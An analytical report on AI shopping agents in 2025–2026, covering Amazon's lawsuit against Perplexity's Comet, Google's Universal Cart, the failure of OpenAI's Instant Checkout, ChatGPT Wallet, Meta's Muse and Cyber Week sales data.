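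On 9 March 2026 Amazon won a federal district court order requiring Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case went on. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not the customers had. Eight days later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold, as Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. When Google announced Universal Cart in May, Comet could still shop on Amazon, but it was unclear whether that would last.

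On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depends on which computer contacts Amazon's. The Comet browser runs on the customer's own machine and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity does not. It added that courts should read the statute's ambiguities narrowly because it is also a criminal law, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution.

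The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in that law. They left open whether Amazon could win on other grounds, such as tort. The decision also does not require Amazon to let agents in, since the court only refused to order Perplexity to stay out.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' power to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. The earlier ruling depended on technical details of how Comet works, so a false description could matter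 a good deal. The lawsuit continues, and no injunction against Comet is in force.

Google's position under the ruling would depend on where its agent runs. An agent that works through Chrome on the shopper's own computer looks a lot like Comet. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so a Meta computer contacts the store. The ruling may not protect an agent built that way, and WSGR Data Advisor advises agent makers to avoid connecting to stores directly from their own computers. Even a complete victory for Perplexity would not put Amazon into Google's native checkout, because a shop has to connect its own systems to UCP before Google can send it an order.

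### Whether Google's catalogue includes Amazon

Google publishes only a total size for its Shopping Graph, and public evidence does not show whether Amazon's listings are included. The robots.txt change of August 2025 is weak evidence that they are not, because it covered AI-related crawlers, and a site can block those while still letting a search engine index its pages. Other shops or the brands themselves also list many of the products on Amazon, so Google can get information about those products without reading Amazon's pages.

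Shoppers will notice the checkout more than the catalogue. Google did not name Amazon among the shops for Universal Cart, so there is no sign that shoppers who see Amazon's prices on Google can check out there. The absence of one of the world's largest online stores is a serious gap in a cart meant to work across retailers.

### Walmart's Sparky and the 35% figure

The most quoted figure in favour of store assistants is for Walmart's assistant, Sparky. AdExchanger reported in May that shoppers who use Sparky in some way spend on average 35% more per order than those who don't. Store owners would have an enormous advantage if Sparky caused that increase, but the shoppers who use it may be different kinds of customer from those who don't.

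Sparky users could average 35% more per order than other Walmart customers even if Sparky never changed what anyone bought. Suppose Walmart took only two kinds of order, a $150 weekly shop and a $50 top-up. If weekly shops made up 58% of Sparky users' orders and 30% of everyone else's, Sparky users would average $108 per order and the others $80.

Sparky's design makes this kind of imbalance likely. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of its AI products, said that Sparky appears when a customer buys the same items every week. It might suggest detergent to someone who buys it every eight weeks and last did so 53 days ago. That person is already a regular customer and would probably have bought the detergent a few days later anyway, in which case Sparky has made this order bigger and the next one smaller. To measure Sparky's effect on spending, Walmart would have to offer it to a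 random half of its customers and compare what each half spent over several months.

Amazon's numbers for Rufus have the same weakness. The company said in 2025 that shoppers who used Rufus were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, but someone who asks whether a charger fits her laptop is already close to buying one. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Amazon also estimated Rufus would bring in an additional $10 billion of sales a year. That is $40 a year for each of 250 million users, which is believable, but the total depends on Amazon's estimate of what those people would have bought without Rufus.

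Walmart has not relied on owning the store. It helped develop UCP, sells through Google, and tried selling inside ChatGPT, with poor results. John Rainey, its chief financial officer, told an investor forum in the spring that he expected AI companies to come between Walmart and some of its customers. He thought better information from AI conversations would make up for part of the loss, because a shopper who has just discussed a hiking trip is a good prospect for a sleeping bag. AdExchanger gave a simpler explanation, that Walmart is rich enough to try every approach and have a few fail.

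### Alibaba's Qwen

Alibaba, which owns both the Taobao marketplace and the Qwen assistant, is the usual example of a store owner that has already succeeded on a large scale. The Next Web gave Qwen 300 million monthly users "on Taobao", but the figure is second-hand and ambiguous. It could mean that 300 million people a month use Qwen to shop on Taobao, or that Qwen has 300 million users in all and Taobao is one of the places it is available. The second reading would be much weaker evidence of AI shopping, so it is safer to treat the figure as a sign that Qwen is very widely used than as a count of AI shoppers.

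On either reading, the figure, like Google's billion, is not a count of orders. It does support the narrower point that a company with a huge marketplace can quickly put an assistant in front of hundreds of millions of people.

Amazon had already shown with Rufus that people in its own markets will use an assistant that a large store puts in front of them, so Qwen adds little to the American case. The open question in the US is whether shoppers will let the assistant pay, and Qwen's user count has no bearing on that. We can also infer little about Google from that count, because Google would have to get hundreds of separate shops to do what Alibaba can decide for one marketplace.

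### Google's reply

Google's best answer to Jassy is that he was describing assistants that scrape prices from web pages, which are often out of date. Since March 2026, UCP has given agents a way to avoid this by fetching current prices, stock levels and variants, such as sizes and colours, directly from a retailer's catalogue. UCP has also added identity linking, which lets logged-in shoppers keep the member prices and free shipping they would get on the retailer's own site.

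Better data seems to help. Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, said that visits from AI searches using Shopify's catalogue ended in a purchase twice as often as visits from AI searches in general, which often rely on scraped or outdated information. Shopify has an interest in promoting its catalogue, and the shops in it may differ from the rest. Still, the difference is large, and it is what one would expect if bad data were a main reason that outside assistants do poorly.

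Google can also compare shops. Amazon's assistant has little reason to tell a shopper that Target sells the same charger for $4 less. Shop Direct doesn't fix this, because it covers products that Amazon doesn't sell. The larger the purchase, the more a comparison can save her, and the less it matters that Amazon remembers her past orders.

This answers the complaint about prices much better than the complaint about history. Identity linking carries over a shopper's benefits, but not a full record of what she has bought and returned. Google would have to build that record from its own data or ask her for it, and in a Quad and Harris poll cited by Digiday, 54% of Americans disliked the idea of giving AI access to their shopping history. Amazon doesn't have to ask, because it made the sales. UCP also doesn't speed up a small shop's deliveries. Google therefore has the stronger case for products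 people compare before buying, while Amazon has the stronger case for products they buy repeatedly.

### Amazon's results since May

Amazon's sales since May show no sign that outside assistants are drawing customers away. Amazon (2026) reported third-quarter net sales of $201.9 billion, up 12% on the year before, and operating income of $28.1 billion. Much of that came from cloud computing. In the North American stores business, sales rose 6% to $112.9 billion and operating income rose from $4.8 billion to $8.7 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

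The 6% understates the store's growth because Prime Day, Amazon's big summer sale, fell mostly in the second quarter this year but entirely in the third quarter last year. Amazon said the company's growth would have been about four percentage points higher without this shift. That is roughly $7 billion, and if nearly all of it belongs to the stores, their worldwide growth would have been about 10% rather than the reported 6%.

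Amazon's advertising business, the one outside agents threaten most directly, grew 11% to $19.64 billion in the third quarter (Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026)), after growing 26% in the second (Amazon, 2026). Prime Day probably explains part of the slowdown, since brands advertise heavily around the sale. In its July results, Amazon also said that it had delivered over 40% more items same-day or overnight in the first half of the year, and that groceries and everyday essentials were growing well ahead of the rest of the business. Purchase history and fast delivery matter most for these products.

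None of these figures covers Alexa for Shopping alone, so they cannot show whether the assistant led to any sales that the old search bar would not have. Amazon expects sales of $240 billion to $247 billion in the fourth quarter, which includes the holiday season. That would be 12% to 16% more than a year earlier.

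## The case that agentic shopping is a mirage

The arguments for Google and for Amazon both depend on people wanting AI to do more of their shopping. On 11 May 2026, eight days before Google announced Universal Cart, an AdExchanger columnist asked whether they do. The columnist defined agentic shopping as people giving agents their payment details and the latitude to buy for them (delegated purchase), and compared it to a mirage because a company cannot tell from a distance whether the oasis is real. Shopify, Instacart and the advertising technology company Criteo had already invested heavily in agentic shopping.

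Most of the column's evidence comes from what executives told investors that spring. The column questions the quality of the agents, how the companies behind them would get paid, and whether much of what those companies call agentic shopping deserves the name.

### Bad data, unsettled payment and AI in the background

Jassy made the same complaint about quality, that outside agents get prices and product details wrong. This is a good reason not to use an agent now, but better data would fix it, so it is weak evidence that nobody ever will. The columnist saw an opportunity for Shopify, Criteo and Instacart, which hold large, current product catalogues that AI companies need.

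Payment is a harder problem. In December 2025 Criteo showed reporters early tests of advertising in an unnamed company's AI assistant. Criteo's chief executive, Michael Komasinski, acknowledged the two companies were nowhere near agreeing how Criteo would be paid. It might earn a fee when its suggestion led to a sale, a price per thousand ad views, or a licence fee for its data.

Whether a shopping assistant earns money from commissions or advertising affects what everyone involved will build. Suppose an assistant shows a $27 charger to a thousand people and five buy it. A 5% commission would bring in $6.75, while advertising at $20 per thousand views would bring in $20 even if nobody bought the charger. These rates are invented, but a company paid by the view has much less reason to perfect a checkout than one paid by the sale.

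By May, Criteo was placing ads in ChatGPT and charging by the view. It measured its progress by the number of clients it signed up, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Glickman, told investors that its forecast assumed no material revenue from agentic AI. In the column's interpretation, this showed that Criteo was hoping a way to make money would appear soon. Criteo's shares had just fallen 20% in one morning after it reported weak first-quarter results and lowered its forecast for the year.

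Agentic shopping may also be financially unattractive to retailers. In *An Agentic Commerce Reality Check*, the analyst Andrew Lipsman, who has called agentic commerce a "collective hallucination", compares two EMARKETER forecasts. Sales completed on AI platforms would reach $28 billion by 2029, while yearly spending on ads sold by retailers and similar companies would grow by $48 billion from its 2025 level. If retailers keep 10% of online sales and 60% of advertising revenue as profit, the AI sales would earn them $2.8 billion and the extra ads $29 billion. Those margins are Lipsman's assumptions, and a retailer can pursue both kinds of income. But shoppers have to visit a retailer's site to see its ads, so a retailer that trades visits for sales in a chat could earn less overall.

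The remaining doubt is about what counts as agentic shopping. Someone who buys detergent because Sparky suggested it has not let a bot do her research or pay for her, and the columnist doubted that she would call herself an agentic shopper. Walmart also put Sparky inside ChatGPT in 2026, where its best sellers were protein and vitamin supplements. Danker, the executive in charge of it, suspected that the buyers had just started taking GLP-1 drugs, used for weight loss and diabetes, and had asked what they needed to know. The AI influenced what those people bought, which makes this AI-assisted rather than agentic shopping. On this view, AI improves existing stores in the background without displacing any of them.

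The columnist's main question was whether a given company could get enough leverage in agentic shopping to make money from it, and the column did not conclude that agentic shopping was a mirage. It opens with reasons for optimism, including rapid growth in Shopify's orders from AI searches and the higher spending of Sparky's users. It also reports that almost 20% of Amazon shoppers who engage with a brand through Rufus go on to ask for more information about it, although that measures curiosity more than buying. Instacart's chief executive said engagement was still at a very early stage but expected AI assistants to bring in additional demand.

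The columnist wrote about the subject again the following week, after Google's announcement. AdExchanger reported that many people saw OpenAI's retreat from its own checkout as a reason to think agentic shopping was a mirage. In May, that retreat was the closest thing the sceptics had to experimental evidence.

### How Instant Checkout worked

OpenAI opened Instant Checkout to free and paying ChatGPT users in the United States on 29 September 2025. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a user asking for running shoes under $100. ChatGPT showed products from across the web, some with a "Buy" button. The user tapped it, confirmed the order, address and card, and paid without leaving the chat. Because the user confirmed every step, this was native checkout, though OpenAI presented it as a first step toward agentic commerce.

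The button used the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI wrote with the payments company Stripe. ChatGPT sent the order to the merchant's own system, which accepted or declined it. The merchant then charged the customer through its usual payment provider and shipped the goods. ChatGPT sent an encrypted token instead of the card number, and the token worked only for that merchant and that amount. The shop remained the merchant of record, as with Google's later protocol.

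OpenAI tried to make Instant Checkout easy for merchants to adopt. Those that already used Stripe could turn it on with as little as one line of code, and others could keep their existing payment company. Merchants paid what OpenAI called a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI promised that products with Instant Checkout would get no preference in the results. But when several merchants sold the same product, offering Instant Checkout was one factor in their ranking, so a merchant without it risked appearing below a competitor that had it.

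At launch, users could buy only from American Etsy sellers, and only one item at a time. OpenAI said that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon" and that multi-item carts would follow.

Walmart signed up two weeks later. Doug McMillon, then its chief executive, said in the announcement (Walmart, 2025) that online shopping had long consisted of a search bar and a long list of results, and that this was about to change. In November, Walmart made about 200,000 products available through the checkout, according to Search Engine Land.

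### Few merchants and few purchases

OpenAI had said that a million Shopify merchants were on their way to ChatGPT, but very few had arrived by March 2026. Shopify's president, Finkelstein, told an investor conference on 3 March that only around a dozen were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that Shopify had privately put the number at nearly 30 and rising about a month earlier. Even 30 is only about three in every 100,000 of the merchants OpenAI expected.

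The low count could reflect slow onboarding as well as a lack of interest among merchants. They had to apply to use the feature, and OpenAI decided how quickly to let them in.

Sales through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout were poor even where there was plenty to buy. Etsy offered millions of items from the start, but a spokesperson said in March that it had not produced a large volume of sales. The spokesperson found this unsurprising because the channel was new to many shoppers, and Etsy was pleased with the visitors that ChatGPT's recommendations sent to its site. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), which reported these remarks, also cites several others involved who said the programme did not drive sales.

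In early March, The Information reported that OpenAI would scale the feature back. OpenAI's staff had noticed that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* noted that the change would also cost OpenAI potential revenue, since the company had planned to take a fee on each sale.

OpenAI gave a different explanation in public. On 24 March, it wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version of Instant Checkout had lacked the flexibility it wanted to give merchants. Merchants would now use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find products. The staff had attributed the problem to shoppers instead, but the two explanations are compatible.

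### Walmart's threefold difference

The most precise evidence came from Walmart. Danker told Wired that products sold inside ChatGPT converted at a third of the rate of products that required clicking through to Walmart's website. PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* dates the interview to 18 March and calls this one of the first hard results any major retailer had disclosed. Danker called the in-chat experience "unsatisfying" and confirmed that Walmart was moving away from it.

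Walmart's comparison is imperfect because it covered two different selections of products, and the 200,000 in the checkout may have been harder to sell than the rest. Clicking through to a shop also takes some effort, so the people who do it are already more interested than those who only see a "Buy" button.

The second problem could be large. Imagine that ChatGPT shows a blender with a "Buy" button to 1,000 people and ten buy it. It shows a similar blender without the button to another 1,000, of whom 300 click through to Walmart and nine buy. If each viewing in the chat counts as a visit, the chat converts at 1% and the website at 3%, even though the chat sold one more blender. Whether something like this happened depends on what Walmart counted as a visit. Danker had the full data and still gave up on the feature, which suggests a real shortfall, but the factor of three is not a reliable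 measure of how much shoppers dislike paying in a chat.

Danker's explanation centered on single-item checkout and had little to do with distrust of AI. Customers feared that checking out after every item would bring them five boxes when they wanted one. Many already had things in their Walmart cart and did not want to buy a blender separately from the batteries and cereal they had saved there. Retail TouchPoints reported that Danker also approved of OpenAI's decision to stop after five months rather than spend years trying to fix the feature.

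### Unwilling shoppers or an unfinished product

OpenAI's checkout may have failed either because people do not want to pay inside an AI chat or because it had too few shops, unreliable stock information and no cart. The first explanation was much more worrying for Google, since it could fix the faults in the second.

Several surveys from the period seem to support the first reading. In March 2026, Forrester asked regular users of AI answer services in the US, UK and Canada what they used them for, and completing a purchase came last. Radial, which ships orders for retailers, surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that nearly two-thirds were uncomfortable sharing payment details with AI agents. Criteo found that 47% of regular users of AI shopping assistants mainly used them to compare products rather than to buy, and that 96% also shopped through other channels.

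These results are weaker than they look. Instant Checkout had launched only in the US, so most of Forrester's British and Canadian respondents had little opportunity to buy anything in a chat, and the Americans could choose from only a few merchants. Criteo's 96% would also include someone who buys in ChatGPT every week and still visits a supermarket.

The case that OpenAI's Instant Checkout was unfinished is easier to document. In October 2025 a senior executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that, to be ready, it needed features including live stock levels, coupons, loyalty schemes and store collection. OpenAI never supplied them. Forrester found that ChatGPT sometimes offered items that were out of stock, or exclusive products that the retailer had never meant to sell there. It called the lack of inventory management disastrous and thought OpenAI had ended the experiment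 early.

Etsy is the most useful test of whether the unfinished product or shoppers' reluctance explains the weak sales, because the product's faults mattered less there. People often buy a handmade vase by itself, so the lack of a cart was a smaller problem than at Walmart. Etsy buyers also don't expect same-day store pickup, and there was no shortage of goods. If the unfinished product were the whole explanation, Etsy should have done noticeably better than Walmart, but it didn't report high sales either. This suggests that shoppers were somewhat reluctant to pay in a chat, or at least had no strong wish to. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Etsy published no conversion rate and wrong stock information is especially harmful when a seller has only one of an item.

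Merchants had their own reasons to welcome the retreat. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that a retailer wants to show a customer other products before she pays, and merely supplies replacements if someone else controls the sale. DoorDash, Instacart and Lowe's preferred to let ChatGPT help with discovery and to handle the transaction themselves. Expedia reported high conversion rates among visitors sent by AI services, and said that travellers wanted to book with a brand they trusted. Merchants' interest in controlling the sale may therefore influence what they say customers want.

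The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Shoppers had little reason to pay inside ChatGPT as it was, and the faults discouraged them further. The evidence does not show that they would refuse a better checkout. It is also very weak evidence about delegated purchase, because Instant Checkout never let an agent buy anything without the user's approval.

### What Google's design fixes

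Google's design mostly addresses the second reading. In March, while OpenAI was withdrawing its checkout, Google was adding live catalogue data, carts and loyalty accounts to UCP, which covers most of what the retail executive had asked for. By the time Universal Cart opened in October, Google could name several of the largest American retailers as participants, and Shopify had switched on UCP for all its stores.

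Google's cart solves Danker's problem of the five boxes mainly when the shopper pays at Walmart instead of through Google. A shopper who saves a blender and a toaster from Walmart in Google's cart can buy both in one order. But if she already has batteries and cereal in Walmart's own cart, she can't add them to that order, because items move only from Google's cart to the shop's. If she pays through Google, the blender and toaster will presumably arrive separately from the rest. To get everything in one delivery, she has to send them to Walmart's cart and pay there.

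Nothing in the design makes a reluctant shopper want to pay in a chat. Gupta responded to this doubt by saying that more people were coming to AI services to shop, with richer queries. AdExchanger called the remark about queries "the perfectly Freudian addendum". Richer queries were evidence only that people were searching, and OpenAI's users had also searched without going on to buy.

Google does have two protections that OpenAI lacked. First, its "Buy" buttons also appear outside chats, in ordinary search results and in YouTube ads, and Google planned to extend them to Maps for hotel bookings and food deliveries. A shopper who dislikes paying through a chatbot may not mind paying on a product listing. Second, if she prefers to finish on the shop's site, Google can still earn from the ad that brought her there, whereas OpenAI earned its checkout fee only if she completed the purchase in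 the chat.

### Shopify's thirteenfold growth

The best evidence that agentic shopping is not a mirage came from Shopify. In early May, Finkelstein told investors that orders from AI searches were up nearly 13 times and that traffic from AI to Shopify's stores had grown eightfold in a year. New buyers were also ordering from AI searches at nearly twice the rate they did from unpaid search engine results.

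Without a starting number, these multiples could describe a negligible share of orders or one large enough to change the business. Assuming other orders stayed level, AI searches would now account for about 0.13% of Shopify orders if they had brought in one in 10,000 a year earlier, and nearly 12% if they had brought in one in a hundred.

Lipsman's column suggests that such growth figures usually start from a small base. Adobe's most quoted statistic from the 2025 holiday season was a 693% increase in visits from AI tools to retail sites. Lipsman checked the same trend in data from the research firm Sensor Tower, which covers more of the large retailers, and found that AI's share of traffic had risen steeply, from 0.1% to 0.6%, but more than 99% of visits still came from elsewhere.

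Lipsman is sceptical about agentic commerce, but the same data independently supports the claim about Google's reach. A popular chart had ranked ChatGPT as the second-largest shopping site in the US, based on an estimate that 2.1% of its users' prompts concerned products they could buy. Lipsman repeated the exercise with Sensor Tower's visit counts and found that Amazon, Walmart, eBay, Target and Home Depot all had more traffic than ChatGPT's shopping-related share, with Amazon's 27 times as large. Google, which the original chart left out, ranked above all of these sites, even though Lipsman counted only the 14.5% of its searches that were commercial.

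Shopify's growth multiples, 13 times for orders and eight times for visits, imply that each visit from an AI search had become about 60% more likely to end in an order. This holds whatever the starting numbers were, assuming that both multiples cover the same searches and the same period.

But these shoppers were mostly buying on the shops' own websites. Only a dozen to 30 Shopify merchants had native checkout in ChatGPT early in the year, far too few to produce growth on that scale across the platform. Shopify's figures are good evidence that AI-assisted shopping is real and growing quickly. They offer almost no evidence on whether people will pay inside a chat or let an agent pay for them, so Finkelstein and the sceptics could both be right.

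### What OpenAI offers shoppers now

After March, OpenAI rebuilt shopping in ChatGPT to focus on helping users choose products. Users can upload a picture for inspiration and compare items side by side, with prices and reviews. OpenAI also repurposed ACP to carry product listings and promotions from retailers such as Target, Sephora and Best Buy. Shopify merchants appear automatically because OpenAI takes their listings from Shopify's catalogue. Buyers pay on the merchant's own store, which opens in a browser inside the ChatGPT app.

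Retailers that want more can build an app within ChatGPT. Walmart's app lets customers link their accounts, use loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart. But Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce* found that most merchants appeared to use these apps to send customers to their own sites, although the apps can technically take payments.

In June, OpenAI agreed with Visa to build a system that would let users cap spending and restrict an agent to certain merchants, while Visa handled fraud checks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November, when it launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. The wallet works with dots, OpenAI's AI agents, and is open only to adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro.

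OpenAI's agent can find an item and fill in the order, but it cannot pay by itself. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or Face ID. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. The user keeps her card's rewards and its protection against defective items. OpenAI expects people eventually to set limits and leave the buying to the agent, but for now it requires a security check for every purchase.

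The wallet avoids one of Instant Checkout's main weaknesses. Shops no longer have to join a programme, because the payment goes through the card systems they already use, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). But OpenAI's agents have to get past shops' defences against bots. Some sites block the agents by accident, and fraud software can mistake a genuine order for theft. Other sites block them deliberately. Amazon stops the agents from buying, and United Airlines announced two days before the launch that it would block agents from booking tickets.

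OpenAI has not settled the payment question that concerned AdExchanger in May, and for now it takes no share of purchases. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reported that Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments products, described the wallet as the next step after product discovery, for people who have found something they are excited to buy. The wallet's audience is still a small part of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so even an enthusiastic response would reveal little about ordinary shoppers.

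### Meta's Muse

Meta reached a much wider public with Muse, a free personal agent for American adults that it launched in September. Within two weeks, Muse topped Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, told CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* that this was an important step for AI and consumers, though not a tipping point. But the ranking reflects demand for the whole app, which also messages friends and plans evenings out, so many users may never have bought anything with it.

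Muse's advantage is what Meta knows about people's tastes. It can draw on years of activity on Meta's social networks and turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. After finding a product, it goes through the shop's checkout, shows the user the total and, once she approves, pays through Link, Stripe's payment service. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

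Amazon was blocking Meta's new agent, Muse, when Shopify agreed in September to let it buy from all Shopify stores (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify, gets blocked by Amazon*), using the checkout of Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service (Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). An analysis of Muse's code had already found three ways of checking out, one of which sends Shopify orders over UCP, Google's protocol, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*. UCP can therefore succeed even when sales bypass Google's cart.

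Meta brought Muse to the UK in November with the same limit on its independence. A user can ask Muse to find a gift, then close the app while the agent compares options. But she must approve each purchase separately, even if she has connected the shop and saved her card (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

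## Whether shoppers let AI complete the purchase

In May 2026 the public evidence on whether people would let AI buy for them came mostly from opinion surveys and OpenAI's failed Instant Checkout. Much better evidence came six months later, during Cyber Week, the five days from Thanksgiving on 26 November to Cyber Monday. Companies published dozens of figures about AI and shopping that week. Most covered AI-assisted shopping, some covered purchases that an agent prepared and a person approved, and none covered delegated purchases alone.

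### What people told pollsters

Bain's September 2025 survey was the most directly relevant to Google. In it, 16% of respondents trusted Google and other technology companies to handle a whole purchase, less than the share who trusted retailers' own AI tools. EMARKETER published the percentages without the sample size or the exact question. Some respondents may have pictured a chatbot that fills in the order and waits for approval, which would be native checkout rather than delegated purchase.

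Few of those people could have tried either, since even Instant Checkout opened only at the end of that month. Their answers are therefore reasonable evidence of their first reactions but not of their habits.

By the autumn of 2026 many more people had tried shopping with AI. In an October Morning Consult poll for Visa, reported by Wahba (2026) in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54% of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle transactions on their behalf. The 54% includes anyone who once asked a chatbot for a gift idea, so it measures AI-assisted shopping. The 23% could refer to native checkout or delegation, depending on how respondents understood "handle". It is higher than Bain's 16% for Google, but the questions were too different to show that trust had grown.

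People seem much more willing to take AI's advice than to let it pay. Salesforce, a business software company, surveyed 501 Australians before Cyber Week, and 78% trusted the recommendations they got from AI. Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* reported that 37% had tried a personal agent, though they may not have bought anything with it. In the US, 59% of consumers planned to use AI to help with their holiday shopping, according to a National Retail Federation figure in NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026).

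### Visits that began with AI

Cyber Week brought plenty of AI-assisted shopping, as the surveys had suggested it would. Cyber Monday visits to US retail sites from AI chat services and browsers rose 91% in a year, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Those visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, up from 17% a year earlier. For each of these purchases, a person clicked a link to the shop's site and bought in the usual way.

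Some of the 72% probably reflects who these shoppers are. PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that heavy AI shoppers expected to spend 46% more than average. Wahba reported Kohl's chief executive, Michael Bender, as saying that agentic shopping was still small but drew people who spent more than average. Shoppers with long lists and big budgets have more use for an assistant, and would buy more however they reached the site.

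However, people arriving from AI services seem to have been keen shoppers who were still deciding what to buy. Adobe found that they spent 94% more time on the shops' sites than other visitors and viewed 47% more pages per visit, up from 2% more a year earlier. Someone who had already chosen a particular charger would need only one page. Each AI visit also brought in 103% more revenue. Since those visits were 72% more likely to end in a purchase, this implies their orders were about 18% larger.

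In a November analysis described by Wahba, Bain found that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. If they accounted for 1% on Cyber Monday and brought in twice the usual revenue per visit, they would have produced about 2% of the day's sales, or roughly $310 million. Paid search produced 31.5% of sales, and its share had grown by 5% since the previous year. This benefits Google, the largest seller of search ads, whether or not anyone uses its cart.

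Adobe measures AI traffic by clicks on links, so it may miss purchases made through Google's native checkout. If native checkout became popular, Adobe's count of AI visits could even fall, because shoppers would pay on Google instead of clicking through to the retailer's site.

Other companies also reported traffic growth. Salesforce measured a 123% rise in visits referred by AI (International Business Times, *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm*, 2026) and a 67% rise in the US alone (The Agile Brand Guide, *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News*, 2026). The shop-software company commercetools reported that traffic from AI shopping agents had quadrupled in a month (Lagonsin, *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, 2026). The commercetools figure counts visits by software, so an agent that checks the price of a toaster at twenty shops adds twenty visits,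 even if its owner buys only one toaster or none.

### Salesforce's $75.8 billion

The season's largest figure was a Salesforce forecast. On 19 November the company predicted $75.8 billion of "AI-driven sales", or 21% of the $357 billion it expected people to spend online worldwide from 24 to 30 November. That phrase comes from its press release, reprinted as The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, described the same $75.8 billion as sales influenced by AI and agents.

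AI's influence on an order can be slight. Salesforce also expected AI recommendations to influence one holiday order in five, which is so close to 21% that recommendations probably account for most of the total. If the count includes recommendations on shops' own sites, the $75.8 billion includes purchases such as socks that a shopper saw displayed next to her new shoes.

The growth rate also suggests that AI-influenced sales did not depend mainly on new assistants. Salesforce forecast that these sales would rise 13%, although visits to retail sites from AI had risen 104%. Agents were placing almost no orders around Black Friday 2025, but Slashdot's *AI Helps Drive Record $11.8B in Black Friday Online Spending* (2025) noted that Salesforce credited AI and agents with influencing $14.2 billion of online sales that day.

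After Cyber Week, Salesforce reported that one in five shoppers had started with AI and that brands with their own AI shopping agents had grown sales 69% faster than traditional retailers (The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026)). In its November forecast, Salesforce had said such brands were growing seven times as fast. The two comparisons may cover different periods, but the gap between them is a reason to be careful with both. Brands that install an AI agent early may also have been growing faster already.

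### Orders that agents placed

The best figure for purchases that AI completed is much smaller. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed in the same period of 2025. Stripe's total has probably grown since then, so the real share for 2026 was probably a little lower.

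Stripe's data covers only payments on its own network, but Yang reported in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that the company had taken a leading position in payments by agents such as Muse and Instinct. Even if Stripe handled only a quarter of all agents' orders, the total would be $80 million, or about 0.2% of the $41.5 billion that Adobe counted in US online spending over those four days.

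Two other estimates of the agents' share differ by a factor of about 25. Bain puts agentic purchases at 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026). *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the share at one order in about 6,150, or 0.016%.

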